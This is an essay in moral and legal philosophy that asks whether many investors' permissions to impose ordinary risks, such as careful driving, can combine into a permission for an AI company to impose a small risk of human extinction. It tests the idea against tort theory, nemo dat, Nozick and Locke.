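# Whether Many People's Permissions to Impose Ordinary Risks Add Up to a Permission to Impose a Catastrophic One

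## The argument from many small permissions

People put one another at risk of death every day, and usually nobody thinks they need to ask first. A woman who drives to work creates a small chance that she will kill a cyclist or a child at a crossing. She has a licence, her brakes work and she keeps to the speed limit. If she hits no one, she has not wronged the people along her route, although none of them agreed to the risk. The usual explanation is that most of them drive too, and put her in much the same danger.

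Suppose a company with ten million shareholders uses their money to build a product that will very probably be useful but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. Few people would let a single driver impose a risk like that for the sake of her commute. But each shareholder supplied only one ten-millionth of the money, and each is permitted, as the driver is, to endanger strangers a little. The question is whether these ten million permissions add up to a permission for the company to impose the larger risk.

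The question matters now because the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, are warning of catastrophe and selling shares to the public. Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic sold 980 million shares in November 2026, according to *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (Direct Message News, 2026). Its rival OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for a share sale in June, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (ABC News, 2026).

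Companies address such warnings to people who may buy the shares, but Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, is concerned with everyone else. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that is opening, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everybody in the car. The driver asks his passengers, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a dangerous model has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives are at stake. Yet Häggström concedes that asking them one by one would not work either. If everyone has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead, and if some people have none, they bear the risk without having agreed to it. He looks instead to democratic elections in which voters understand the danger. Pooling would be much simpler, since the company would draw on permissions that people already have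 and would not need consent from the people it endangers.

### The premises and their terms

The case for pooling can be set out in four lines:

1. Each person may impose small risks of death on others without their consent, as drivers do.
2. People may combine what each of them may do separately.
3. Investors combine through the company they finance, whose managers act on their behalf.
4. So the company may impose the combined risk, even if the combined risk is one of catastrophe.

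Here "may" expresses a *permission*, which is only the absence of a duty not to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights gives the example of a driving licence, whose holder has no duty not to operate certain kinds of vehicle in certain ways. The permission doesn't extend to other vehicles or other ways of driving. One person has a *claim* that another do something only if the other owes her a duty to do it, so if driving is permissible, pedestrians have no claim that the driver stay at home.

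*Authority* is a standing to do what would otherwise wrong others, and it has to come from someone entitled to give it. A surgeon has it from the patient. The driver has none, because nobody on the pavement gave her any. In *The Ethics of Shareholding*, Langtry (2002) distinguishes several senses of "authorise", two of which matter here. In one, a landowner who lets someone drive across her field gives up her own complaint about the crossing. In the other, a client who appoints a lawyer makes the lawyer her representative. An investor can authorise a company in both senses, by giving up any complaint about the danger to herself and by having the managers act for her. Neither act removes the complaint of a stranger who owns no shares. The argument therefore has to begin from permissions to impose risks about which strangers have no complaint in the first place.

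A *principal* is someone on whose behalf another person, the *agent*, acts. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), the relationship arises when the principal agrees that the agent will act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent consents. Economists and lawyers commonly picture shareholders as principals who hire directors and officers as their agents, and *Team Production Theory* describes this picture as dominant in debates about corporate governance. In law, however, shareholders are neither principals nor agents of the corporation, its board or one another, according to Dalley's *Shareholder (and Director) Fiduciary Duties and Shareholder Activism*.

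Premise 3, that investors combine through the company, therefore has to rest on a moral relationship, and a legal one is not enough. Langtry tries to show that there is such a moral relationship. He argues that the directors get their authority from the shareholders collectively, who are not a separate body from the individual shareholders. So each shareholder must authorise the board to act for her, on condition that all the others do so too. Hardly anyone who buys shares has this in mind, but Langtry answers that people who sign a contract without reading it have still consented to its terms. This seems enough to make investors principals in a moral sense, though it leaves open what they can pass on.

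A risk is *reciprocal* when people impose the same kind of risk on one another to roughly the same degree. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher 1972), which is about who must pay for accidents, gives the example of two aircraft flying near each other. An aircraft flying over a house imposes a *non-reciprocal* risk, because the people inside impose no comparable risk on the pilot. A *catastrophic* risk is a risk of death or irreversible harm on the scale of a society or of humanity.

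*Expected deaths* are the probability of an outcome multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For a product with one chance in a million of killing all eight billion people alive, the sum is

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

Häggström does the same calculation for the release of a new AI model. He gives the result serious weight but does not consider it decisive on its own, because decision theorists still disagree about how to treat very small probabilities of very large losses.

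### Two versions of pooling

The three premises conflate two ideas about what an investor does. On the **transfer version**, investors give the company their existing permissions to impose ordinary risk. Suppose that each of the ten million shareholders would have had a 1 in 1,250 chance of killing a stranger over a lifetime of careful driving (a figure chosen to make the totals match). They all sell their cars, buy shares with the money and tell the managers to use their allowance of risk instead. As drivers, they would have been expected to kill 8,000 people in total. The company's product is also expected to kill 8,000, so by that measure the exchange leaves strangers no worse off.

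This version depends above all on premise 3, which requires that combining through a company transfers the investors' permissions to the managers, and that a permission to drive can become a permission to do something else. Even if both are possible, the premise is awkward because real investors go on driving, so they would be using the same permission to endanger people twice, once themselves and once through the managers.

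On the **contribution version**, each investor adds only a small and therefore permitted share of the company's risk, so the whole risk is permitted. A retired teacher invests a few hundred dollars in the company. Her money pays for one ten-millionth of the work, so her share of the one-in-a-million chance of disaster is one in ten trillion. She thinks she may impose a risk that small on other people's lives, just as she may impose the small risk of driving to the shops. The other 9,999,999 shareholders can each reason the same way about their own money.

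The contribution version depends mainly on premise 2, that people may combine what each may do separately, but it also stretches premise 1. Most people accept that a driver may run a small risk of killing somebody. The teacher also needs it to be true that a person may add a small share to a risk of killing everybody. How small her share looks depends on the unit. One in ten trillion is more comforting than the same share counted in expected deaths, which is 8,000 divided by ten million, or 0.0008. That is equivalent to a one in 1,250 chance of killing a single stranger.

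### Nobody gives what he does not have

A legal maxim seems to defeat the argument. It holds that no one gives what they do not have, and ICLR's glossary entry, *Nemo dat quod non habet*, applies it to people who sell stolen goods, who have no title to pass on. Under section 21 of Britain's *Sale of Goods Act 1979*, someone who buys goods from a non-owner selling without the owner's consent gets no better title than the seller had, unless the owner's own conduct prevents him from denying the seller's authority to sell. Business ethicists have extended the rule from property to conduct. *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures* (von Kriegstein 2016) takes from Kenneth Goodpaster the principle that I may not hire someone to do what it would be wrong for me to do myself, and adds that hiring an agent should not create "moral loopholes". By this principle, if no shareholder may run a one-in-a-million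 risk of killing everyone, no shareholder may hire managers to run it for her.

Pooling might get round this, although some permissions cannot be pooled. When ten million people each give a company a hundred dollars, it receives a billion, and nobody has given more than he had. Ten sisters who each own a tenth of a house can together sell the whole of it, although none of them could do so alone. If permissions to endanger people combine in the same way, the managers could end up with a very large one without any investor giving more than he had. But ten drivers who may each drive at 30 miles an hour cannot together permit an eleventh to drive at 300.

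The transfer version also needs a principle that nemo dat does not provide. Nemo dat limits the agent to what the principal may do, but the argument also requires that the investors' agent may do for them whatever they may do themselves. Von Kriegstein thinks this generally holds, with an exception for cases where bringing in an agent would amplify a permissible harm to an impermissible level or kind. He sees no reason to think the exception covers profiting from market failures, such as pollution that harms people who never agreed to it. A company that converts ten million people's driving risks into one risk of extinction is a much better candidate for the exception. The investors could only give permission for many ordinary risks, and it is hard to see how adding more such permissions could produce permission for a risk of another kind.

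None of this applies to the retired teacher. She gives the company money but does not claim to give it any permission, so nemo dat does not count against her. Her claim is only about her own purchase, and it starts from a premise nearly everyone has to accept, that some chances of killing everyone are too small to matter. Häggström accepts it too. He points out that whenever he crosses a street, there is some chance that he sets off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He puts that chance above 10⁻³⁰. If it were wrong to add anything to the probability of disaster, nobody could permissibly leave the house. So there must be some threshold below which adding to the risk is permissible, and one in ten trillion may well fall below it.

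One reply is that the teacher's purchase is wrong however small it is. Langtry holds something close to this about companies that persistently behave badly. A shareholder with a tiny holding cannot stop the misconduct, but she can avoid having it done on her behalf by not buying the shares. She also could not easily claim that she never agreed to anything so dangerous. On Langtry's account, people who appoint an agent are presumed to rule out unduly dangerous methods, but an explicit statement can cancel the presumption, and a prospectus that spells out the danger of catastrophe looks very like such a statement. However, Langtry begins with a company already known to be doing wrong, and the teacher disputes that this company does wrong by imposing its risk. Langtry's argument implies only that she would share any guilt the company had, so it cannot be used to show that the company is guilty.

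The other reply grants that her purchase is harmless enough but denies that all such purchases together must be too. An example from Häggström points this way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström observes that if AI companies allowed themselves a 2% risk for each new model separately, every release would stay within the limit, but after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. (With 35 releases the chance of survival is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.)

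The shareholders' case is slightly different, because the risks of successive models add up, while the shareholders' portions always total one in a million, however many shareholders there are. But this makes the teacher's reasoning look even stranger. On that reasoning, a company whose investors each bore too large a portion of the risk could make the risk permissible by selling the same stock to more people in smaller lots. That can hardly be right, since everyone else on Earth would be in just as much danger as before. It is much harder to say which of the ten million purchases was wrong.

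## Why people may endanger one another at all

Whether a company can use the driver's permission depends on why the driver has it. Nearly everyone agrees that she may drive to work, but philosophers and lawyers explain why in different ways, and each explanation attaches conditions to the permission. For example, if she may endanger people on her route only because they endanger her too, she may not endanger people who pose no risk to her. If investors pass their permissions on to a company, the company must meet the same conditions.

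### Reciprocity and reasonableness

The idea that mutual danger makes a difference owes most to Fletcher's theory of accident law. He contrasts two ways of deciding whether an accident victim can make the injurer pay. Under the *paradigm of reasonableness*, a judge weighs the risk against its benefits to the whole community, and the victim recovers damages only if the risk outweighs the benefits. Under the *paradigm of reciprocity*, the judge ignores the wider benefits and compares the risks that the two parties impose on each other. The victim recovers damages if her injury came from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from those she imposed in return. Despite the "and", Fletcher's examples suggest that either difference is enough. A careless driver imposes the same kind of risk as other drivers, but he has to pay because he imposes more of it.

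The two paradigms often lead to the same result. If two motorists collide while driving normally, neither owes the other anything, under one paradigm because they endangered each other equally and under the other because ordinary driving is useful. The results differ when a useful activity endangers outsiders. Fletcher imagines a streetcar company whose cars occasionally jump the tracks, and which could prevent this only by raising fares substantially. By a cost-benefit calculation, it is better to let the accidents happen and leave the victims uncompensated. Fletcher asks why the passengers should prosper at the expense of the people the streetcars hit.

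Fletcher uses reciprocity to explain two famous cases that seem to have little in common. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which reached the House of Lords in 1868, water from a reservoir on Rylands's land broke into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded the neighboring coal mine, which was operated by a different Fletcher. The contractors who built the reservoir had been careless. Rylands was not answerable for their carelessness and had every right to build, but he still had to pay for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a Minnesota case of 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolhardy but still made the ship's owner pay. Fletcher argues that in both cases the defendant exposed the plaintiff to a kind of danger that the plaintiff did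 not impose in return.

Fletcher then supposes that Rylands had built in textile country, among many other mills, dams and reservoirs. His neighbours would have threatened him with flooding just as he threatened them, and Rylands would have owed nothing. Two sailors who tie up to a single buoy in rough weather and scrape against each other also owe each other nothing, since making one of them pay would only replace a risk of damage with a risk of liability. Similarly, aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground however carefully the pilot flew, but they pay for a mid-air collision only if someone was negligent. American law also reserved a special strict liability for very dangerous activities that are uncommon. Fletcher can explain this limit, because if few people take part in an activity, most of those it endangers impose no similar risk themselves.

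Driving is less reciprocal than the argument for pooling requires. Motorists impose reciprocal risks on one another, but Fletcher lists motoring alongside air pollution and oil spills among the activities that impose non-reciprocal risks on the people around them. A woman driving to work endangers a child at a crossing who does not endanger her, yet hardly anyone thinks she wrongs the child by driving carefully past. Something other than reciprocity must therefore explain at least part of her permission to drive.

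It is also unclear how similar two risks must be to offset each other. Fletcher asks whether riding a bicycle offsets driving a car, and concedes that someone could group baseballs, arrows and bullets together as things people send through the air for sport. An AI company could likewise describe its product and an investor's car as two useful machines with a small chance of killing strangers. Fletcher has no rule to exclude this, and says the right level of abstraction is a matter of judgment. But his own judgments are fairly strict. He treats a reservoir in mining country as a different kind of danger from the mines around it, and it would be odd to accept that and then treat extinction as the same kind of danger as a road accident. The fact that nearly everyone now uses AI does not make the risk reciprocal, because a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe puts nobody at the company in danger.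 Two rival AI companies might impose reciprocal risks on each other, much as Fletcher thinks negligent drivers might, but that affects only what the two companies owe each other.

### Who must pay and who may act

Fletcher asks throughout who must pay once someone is hurt, not which risks people may run. His leading cases involve permissible risks. In a case of strict liability, he writes, the risk is "reasonable and legally immune to injunction". The victim can get damages afterwards, but she could not have got a court to stop the activity.

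This rests on each person's right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. But society's interests may require activities that put some people in more danger than others. Those people cannot forbid the activities, but they can demand compensation if they are injured. Fletcher calls this compensation a "surrogate" for the security they have lost.

This is a problem for both sides of the argument about pooling. A critic cannot conclude that the company may not build its product just because the risk is non-reciprocal, since Rylands's risk was non-reciprocal too. But a defender cannot infer from the reciprocity of driving that each driver owns a permission to impose a certain amount of risk. Reciprocity explains why drivers need not pay one another for ordinary accidents. At most it gives a driver a defence against claims from other drivers, and it is hard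 to see how an AI company could use that defence.

The company might plead instead that it had no choice, since a less careful rival would build the technology if it did not. Fletcher does recognise excuses, even for non-reciprocal risks. He describes a New York case in which the court excused a cab driver who jumped from his moving cab near a crowd of pedestrians to escape a gunman. But on Fletcher's account, a court that excuses someone decides that nobody could fairly have demanded more of him under such pressure. The rule against what he did stays in place, just as acquitting an insane killer does not make murder permissible. So even a successful plea of competitive pressure would not give the company permission to impose the risk. Courts also refuse this excuse to people who created the emergency themselves.

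Some theorists doubt that reciprocity matters even to whether compensation is owed. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that economic analysts of law had attacked the coherence of the idea, and he acknowledged some of its difficulties himself. Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, considers fairness, standing and causation as moral bases for the principle and finds none of them compelling. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. If Slavny is right, reciprocity hardly matters when comparing building AI with driving, and the more important facts are that people outside the company cannot avoid a risk of extinction and that they may still share in the product's benefits.

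### From payment to permission

A theory of permission needs an account of when a risk is reasonable. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) bases such a theory on the right that other people not impose risks of harm on us. This right at first looks far too demanding, since ordinary life would seem to violate it constantly. For that reason, Robert Nozick and others had doubted that a theory of rights could deal with risk at all.

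McCarthy replies that rights are not absolute. Suppose I suddenly need a little of a drug to save my life, and you have plenty of it but are away on holiday. I may take some of yours, but I owe you for it afterwards. I may not take it just for pleasure, or if you need it to stay alive. Following the philosopher Judith Thomson, McCarthy concludes that I may infringe your right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on you.

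He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, as with expected deaths. A man who drives in the country for pleasure each Sunday exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one-in-a-million risk of death. This burdens Jones so little that the driver's pleasure justifies it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital. For some risks, such as exposing somebody to high levels of radiation, no amount of good is normally enough.

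This account gives the company its best argument so far. Its imaginary product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing Jones, the same as the Sunday drive, and presumably does more good than a drive in the country. But the comparison depends heavily on the risk being that small. The 2% risk that Aaronson would accept from continued AI development is 20,000 times greater, about the risk Jones would bear from 380 years of Sunday drives. The comparison also considers only each person's own risk, which is the same for Jones whether he would die alone or with everyone else. There may be objections to killing everyone at once that this leaves out.

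Even where McCarthy's account supports the company, it does not support the transfer version. The driver may endanger Jones because of the good that comes of his drive. If he sells his car and stays at home, that good disappears, and so does the justification for endangering Jones. The company has to justify its risk by the good its own product does. Ten million people's reasons for driving in the country will not make up the difference if the product does too little good, and if it does enough, the company needs only the investors' money, not their permissions.

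The retired teacher in the contribution version relies on her share being small. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* grants that rights seem to lose their force when probabilities are small enough, but adds that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive the limit, and that it would be implausible to set one without regard to the benefits. McCarthy's sliding scale has no such limit. Even a tiny risk needs some good to justify it, though a tiny good is enough. The teacher could point to her dividends, which surely outweigh a one-in-ten-trillion risk to Jones. It is much less obvious that they outweigh the same risk to each of eight billion people. If they don't, she has to appeal to the good the product does, as the company must.

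Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents*, proposes a more demanding version of reciprocity. He asks what terms free and equal people would agree on for imposing risks on one another, given that each wants both to act freely and to stay unhurt. The risks would have to be equal in probability and gravity, and people's reasons for imposing them would have to be good enough and equally good. Everyone would then give up the same amount of security and gain the same amount of freedom. The sums in the transfer version do not meet this standard. The investors' driving and the company's product each come to 8,000 expected deaths, but a likely death on the road differs from an unlikely end of humanity in both probability and gravity.

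Risks that people impose equally on one another must also be worth running. In *Reasonableness and Risk*, a reply to critics of his book of the same name, Keating (2025) points out that drivers impose equal risks on one another whether the speed limit is 55 miles an hour or 100. He compares *Rylands* with *Losee v. Buchanan*, an 1873 New York decision that went the other way. The New York court thought that victims of a non-reciprocal risk were fairly compensated by being free to impose equivalent risks on other people. Keating observes that this invites everyone to "level up". Applied to frontier AI, the court's reasoning would mean that people who object to one company imposing a catastrophic risk are fairly compensated by being free to impose one themselves.

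Keating allows some non-reciprocal risks. Gasoline tankers on public roads could explode, and most people who live near those roads will never want to drive one. But nearly everyone depends on the gasoline, even in Manhattan, where taxis and delivery vans run on it. In his earlier article, Keating argues that people may impose such a risk if its potential victims as a class are better off in the long run with it than without it, judged before anyone knows who the victims will be. He adds that whoever imposes the risk must compensate the people it injures, and that this payment is part of what makes the activity legitimate rather than a penalty for wrongdoing.

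Keating also attaches risks to whole enterprises. *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating 1997) describes the typical dangers of modern life as by-products of planned activities. It distinguishes the characteristic risks that an enterprise adds to the world from the background risks of ordinary living, which nobody can sensibly attribute to one activity in particular. The chance that a child will find the teacher's matches and play with them is a background risk. The danger from the product, however, comes from the company's work, which suggests that dividing it among ten million people cannot make the teacher's one in ten trillion a background risk. Keating is writing about who should pay, so this does not prove that her purchase is wrong.

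### When nobody is left to compensate

If permission to run a non-reciprocal risk comes with a duty to compensate, the company must be able to compensate. Karhu notes in *Non-Compensable Harms* that compensation is impossible when the victim is dead, and says he knows of nobody who has explored how a wrongdoer's duties change when full compensation is impossible.

Keating discusses the limits of compensation for ordinary accidents. The dock in *Vincent* was as good as new once rebuilt, but blasting with explosives can kill. Payment can then support the people who depended on the dead and stop the defendant from profiting by their deaths, but it cannot undo the harm. Keating says this in answer to Diego Papayannis, who reads him as turning liability into a price, so that harming someone and paying damages would be like eating in a restaurant and paying the bill. Keating rejects the comparison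 and cites *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, in which a New York court let a cement plant go on covering its neighbours in dust so long as it paid them. The plant had already taken every available precaution short of closing, and Keating treats that as part of the reason it could stay open.

After an extinction, compensation would be impossible, because there would be no dependants to support, no court to hear a claim and no company to pay it. A permission conditional on compensation therefore seems not to extend to risks that would leave nobody to compensate. Fletcher does not say so, but this fits his idea of compensation as a surrogate for security, since people who cannot have the surrogate keep their claim to security itself. If the duty to compensate instead lapsed because nobody can owe the impossible, a company whose product might kill a thousand people would have to meet a condition that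 a company whose product might kill everyone would escape.

A defender could propose paying people in advance for bearing the risk, rather than for any harm that results. Everyone on Earth might receive a small sum or a share of the profits, although pooling was supposed to make such bargains unnecessary. Payment would at least give something to people who now get nothing for the risk, but some of them would refuse the money, and the company would need a reason to go ahead without their consent.

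### Fried's risk pool

Charles Fried's idea of a *risk pool*, from *An Anatomy of Values* (1970), seems more promising for investors. Fried pictures a common stock of risk that everyone contributes to and may draw on. According to Keating, Fried, like Fletcher, relies on reciprocal risk and on ideals of equal freedom and mutual benefit. Fletcher raises a puzzle about a motorist who runs down a pedestrian who is walking to his own parked car. The pedestrian was not endangering anyone then, but he would have been driving a few minutes later. Fried's pool helps with this puzzle because it lets risks that people impose at different times offset one another.

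If everyone has a share in the pool of permitted risk, an investor who gives up driving seems to leave a share unused. The transfer version requires that someone else be allowed to use it.

Some familiar cases seem to suggest that people can transfer their permissions to impose risk. A taxi driver covers far more miles than most people, often on behalf of passengers who have no car, and nobody complains that she has exceeded her share of risk. But she may also drive around empty looking for a fare, so she doesn't seem to need her passengers' permissions. Other transfers plainly fail. A man who sells his car does not give his neighbour a right to drive twice as fast or to occasionally drive drunk. An ambulance may go faster than other traffic, but Keating explains this by the importance of the journey, so the crew don't need a permission from the patient.

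Strangers also have a reason to object to a trade in unused shares. Most people drive less than they are allowed to, which makes everyone else safer. If people could sell their unused shares, the total danger would rise towards the maximum allowed, while the sellers would give up only journeys they were never going to make. This objection does not apply to investors who stop driving.

Risks can offset one another over time only if people survive to take their turns. I may have little to complain of if you endanger me this morning and I endanger you this afternoon, and we will very probably both be on the road next year. Ordinary drivers impose small risks and leave other people able to do the same. A company that risks killing everyone might end this exchange permanently, including for people who still want to use their own permissions. That makes it hard to see the company as merely using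 permissions that other people no longer want.

### Whether the benefits are enough

Several of these accounts allow the reply that AI benefits everyone, including people who have not invested in it. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) discusses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that everyone has a right not to be put at risk. On his view, this right can give way provided that the risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the endangered person's own advantage.

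Driving meets this standard fairly well. Even a child too young to drive benefits, because other people's driving brings food to the shops and lets a doctor reach her. The system that endangers her also includes speed limits, driving tests and compulsory insurance. A driver's permission depends on this system, so an investor who sells her car and puts the money into an AI company does not transfer that permission to the company. The company would have to show that frontier AI development has an equitable system of its own.

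In the imaginary case the benefits might well be large enough. Most people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of death for a cure for cancer, since their chance of dying of cancer is far higher. But Hansson's condition is still hard to meet, because the advantage has to reach each person at risk, including people too old to see the cure and people too poor to buy it. The advantage also has to come from running the risk. If a more careful programme would have produced the same cure five years later, the risk has only brought the cure forward by five years, though that may matter a great deal to someone who is already ill. Keating's test is similar, since it compares how potential victims would fare with and without the risk.

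The benefits may also have to be larger than the harms they offset. Keating argues that avoiding harm should have priority because death and serious injury are bad for nearly everyone, whatever they want from life, whereas the value of a benefit depends much more on who receives it. Slavny (2024), in *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law*, has reservations about this asymmetry. But even someone who weighs harms and benefits equally needs to know how likely the harm is. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk of a complex technology. Insurers have long records of road deaths, but there is no record of extinctions from which to calculate a figure like one in a million. A person who wonders whether she is better off with the product therefore has to allow for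 the possibility that the true figure is much higher.

If the company met all these conditions, it would have a permission based on what its product does for the people it endangers. A billionaire who owned the whole company could make the same case without ten million investors and their unused permissions to drive.

### Risk as domination

Maheshwari and Nyholm think that imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if they benefit from it. Their example is the residents of Chandler, Arizona, who slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets in 2018. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to join a "beta test". The boy was unhurt, and the family might one day be glad of the cars. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the wrong is *domination*, a term from republican political philosophy. One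 person dominates another if he can interfere with her choices at will and with impunity, even if he never does so, as with a kind slave owner. People have this power over others if they can decide, unchecked, how much danger those others must live with.

Reciprocity does not always remove domination. Two drunk drivers on the same road may impose equal risks, but each still has power over the other's life. This makes Maheshwari and Nyholm's account stricter than Fletcher's, and it may be too strict, because ordinary drivers and people who throw frisbees in crowded parks also endanger others at their own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination counts against these activities too, but that their benefits often outweigh it. They think this is not true of the tests in Chandler. This is the weakest step in their argument, because they do not explain why the benefits outweigh domination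 in one case but not the other.

A better explanation starts from their own remark that domination comes in degrees. A driver answers to the police, her insurer and the courts, and she follows rules that public authorities made. The residents of Chandler had no part in the decision to allow the tests, and their state is known for lax regulation. A company that can risk everyone's life has more extreme power, because people can't move out of its reach and, if everyone died, nobody would be left to punish it.

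On this account, pooling these permissions would make matters worse. Ten million drivers each have a little power over the strangers they pass, and they use it under close supervision. If they could exchange it for a single power over everyone's survival and give that to one board of directors, they would create a new kind of domination, even if the expected number of deaths stayed the same.

Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore add a condition to Hansson's criterion, that risk-taking must not involve domination. Paying people does not satisfy this condition, since someone can take the money and still be at another person's mercy. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving people at risk a part in the decision and a real chance to contest it, along with institutions that keep the risk-takers in check. Shareholders' votes already give them something like this. If all eight billion people held voting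 shares in the company, much of the complaint about domination would disappear. But the company's authority would then come from people voting on a danger to themselves, not from their permissions to endanger strangers on the road.

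## Whether a group can hold a right that none of its members has

According to the transfer version, investors pass their permissions to a company, and these combine into a permission that none of the investors had. Political philosophers have long argued over a similar claim about governments. Many have held that a state gets its powers from its citizens, even though states may tax and imprison people and private citizens may not do this to their neighbours.

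John Locke agreed that governments get their powers this way, and he inferred that the powers must be limited. Section 135 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) describes the power to make laws as the joint power of all the members of a society, who give it up to a person or an assembly. This power cannot exceed what the members had beforehand, because "no body can transfer to another more power than he has in himself". Nobody may kill other people at will, or even destroy himself, so no legislature may have people killed at will.

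This is nemo dat applied to politics, and it seems to rule out the transfer version. But Locke is writing about a power to kill at will, whereas the investors claim only a permission to put strangers in slight danger. He also thinks people form societies to have everyone's strength behind them, so he expects a joint power to be in some sense greater than any one member's. He does not explain in section 135 how to distinguish a large amount of a power people already had from a power none of them had.

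Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a state that does little more than protect people from force and fraud, contains a test case for this question. Nozick imagines people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them. A few independents prefer to punish wrongdoers themselves, using unreliable methods such as consulting tea leaves. One independent who did this every ten years would cause no general alarm, but a large number would put everyone at serious risk of being punished for things they had not done. An agency might therefore want to decide which independents can continue, but Nozick thinks it has no right to do so.

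He argues that an agency's legitimate powers are just the sum of the rights its clients transfer to it. Every right it holds must therefore be "decomposable without residue" into rights that separate individuals hold when acting alone. No individual may decide which independents carry on, so no agency may do so, however many clients it has.

A group may still do some things that no member may do alone. If an action C is identical to D and E together, and one person has the right to do D and another has the right to do E, then the two of them may do C. This is why the ten sisters who jointly own a house may sell it. The sale consists of ten sales of a tenth, and each sister may sell her own tenth, so no further right is needed.

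Nozick considers another way a group could get a new right. A person might have a right to do something if 51 percent of other people agree, so he and enough supporters could do together what none of them could do separately. Nozick denies that anyone's rights have this form. He doesn't argue for this, but it is plausible enough. For example, a man may not take his neighbour's car even if most people on their street agree that he may.

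Shareholders do have something like this right against one another. A majority can usually commit the company to a project that the minority opposes, because all of them accepted majority voting when they bought their shares. People who own no shares haven't accepted it. Even if a majority of the people affected could authorise a risk, the ten million shareholders are only one in 800 of the people the company's product endangers.

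### Taking the company's work apart

On the simplest reading, the transfer version fails Nozick's test. The investors' individual permissions add up to ten million lifetimes of careful driving, and building a frontier AI system is not identical to any amount of driving.

A defender could instead divide the project into steps that any investor may take alone. To build the system, the company buys computer chips, hires engineers and runs an enormous number of calculations. Any investor may buy a chip, hire an engineer or run a few calculations at home. If the whole project consists of steps like these, the company seems to do only what its investors may already do.

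But the same reasoning would permit a bombing. One man may buy a barrel, another gunpowder and a third matches. Together they still may not blow up a house, because someone has to put the barrel under it and light the fuse, and none of them may do that. Similarly, ten million investors who each ran a share of the calculations at home and kept the results to themselves would endanger nobody. The danger comes from combining the results into a single system and using it, which in Nozick's terms is the residue.

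So the argument depends on whether one person acting alone may take that step. If she may, she could let the company take it for her, and the other 9,999,999 permissions are unnecessary. If she may not, nobody in the pool has the permission the company needs. A defender might answer that the danger comes from thousands of small steps that each add a little, not from any single step. That may well be true of much engineering work, but the defender is then using the contribution version of the argument and no longer claiming that permissions are transferred.

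### A kind of act or an amount of risk

To save the transfer version, a defender has to say that each investor has permission to create an *amount of risk* in any way she likes, and not just permission for a *kind of act*, such as driving with care. If each investor's permission covers a 1 in 1,250 chance of killing a stranger, however she creates it, the company passes Nozick's test, because ten million such permissions cover its 8,000 expected deaths.

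No one seems to have a permission like this. A woman might give up driving on the day she gets her licence, before using any of her permission to impose risk. If she then points a gun with 1,250 chambers and one bullet at a stranger asleep on a bench and pulls the trigger once, she imposes no more risk than her driving would have. But she plainly wrongs him, even if the gun does not fire.

Nozick also uses the example of forced Russian roulette. With enough chambers in the gun, the game is no more dangerous to its victim than a mine or a railway is to people passing by. A society might still allow the mine and the railway but prohibit the game, because the game is not valuable enough. In the *Second Treatise*, Locke says that a sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but not to hand over a penny. Officers have their power to preserve the army, and the soldier's money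 has nothing to do with that. Permission to expose someone to grave danger therefore need not include permission to do him a trivial harm of another kind.

Permission to do a kind of act can depend on how much danger the act creates, as speed limits show. But a limit on danger is not a supply that people can save or share, so a driver who stays well below the speed limit does not build up an unused allowance that she can give to a friend.

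If people did have permissions for amounts of risk, someone would have to specify the amounts. Nozick considers a rule on which an act violates a person's rights if the expected harm to him reaches some fixed value. But the natural-rights tradition regards stealing even a penny as a violation, so the value could hardly be higher than the harm of losing a penny. Suppose that losing one's life counts as a loss of $10 million. The one-in-a-million risk that a Sunday driver imposes on Jones then counts as a loss of $10, a thousand times the loss of a penny. With a limit this low, the investors would have no permission to drive that they could hand over to the company. The company's product puts Jones at the same risk as the Sunday drive, so a limit high enough to allow the drive would also allow the product, and the company would need nothing from its investors.

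Permissions for kinds of act raise the same difficulty that Fletcher had with kinds of risk, because a broad enough description makes almost any two acts alike. Nozick points out that Russian roulette is a dangerous way of "having fun" and that a hazardous manufacturing process is a dangerous way of "earning a living". Like Fletcher, he has no general method for choosing between such descriptions.

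His own judgments about cases are fairly clear, however. People who stop an epileptic from driving, for their own safety, must compensate him, because nearly everyone drives and life without a car is hard. People who stop a factory owner from using an efficient but very risky process owe him nothing, because he can earn a living in some other way, even if it is less profitable. Investors in an AI company are much more like the factory owner, because they can invest in something else.

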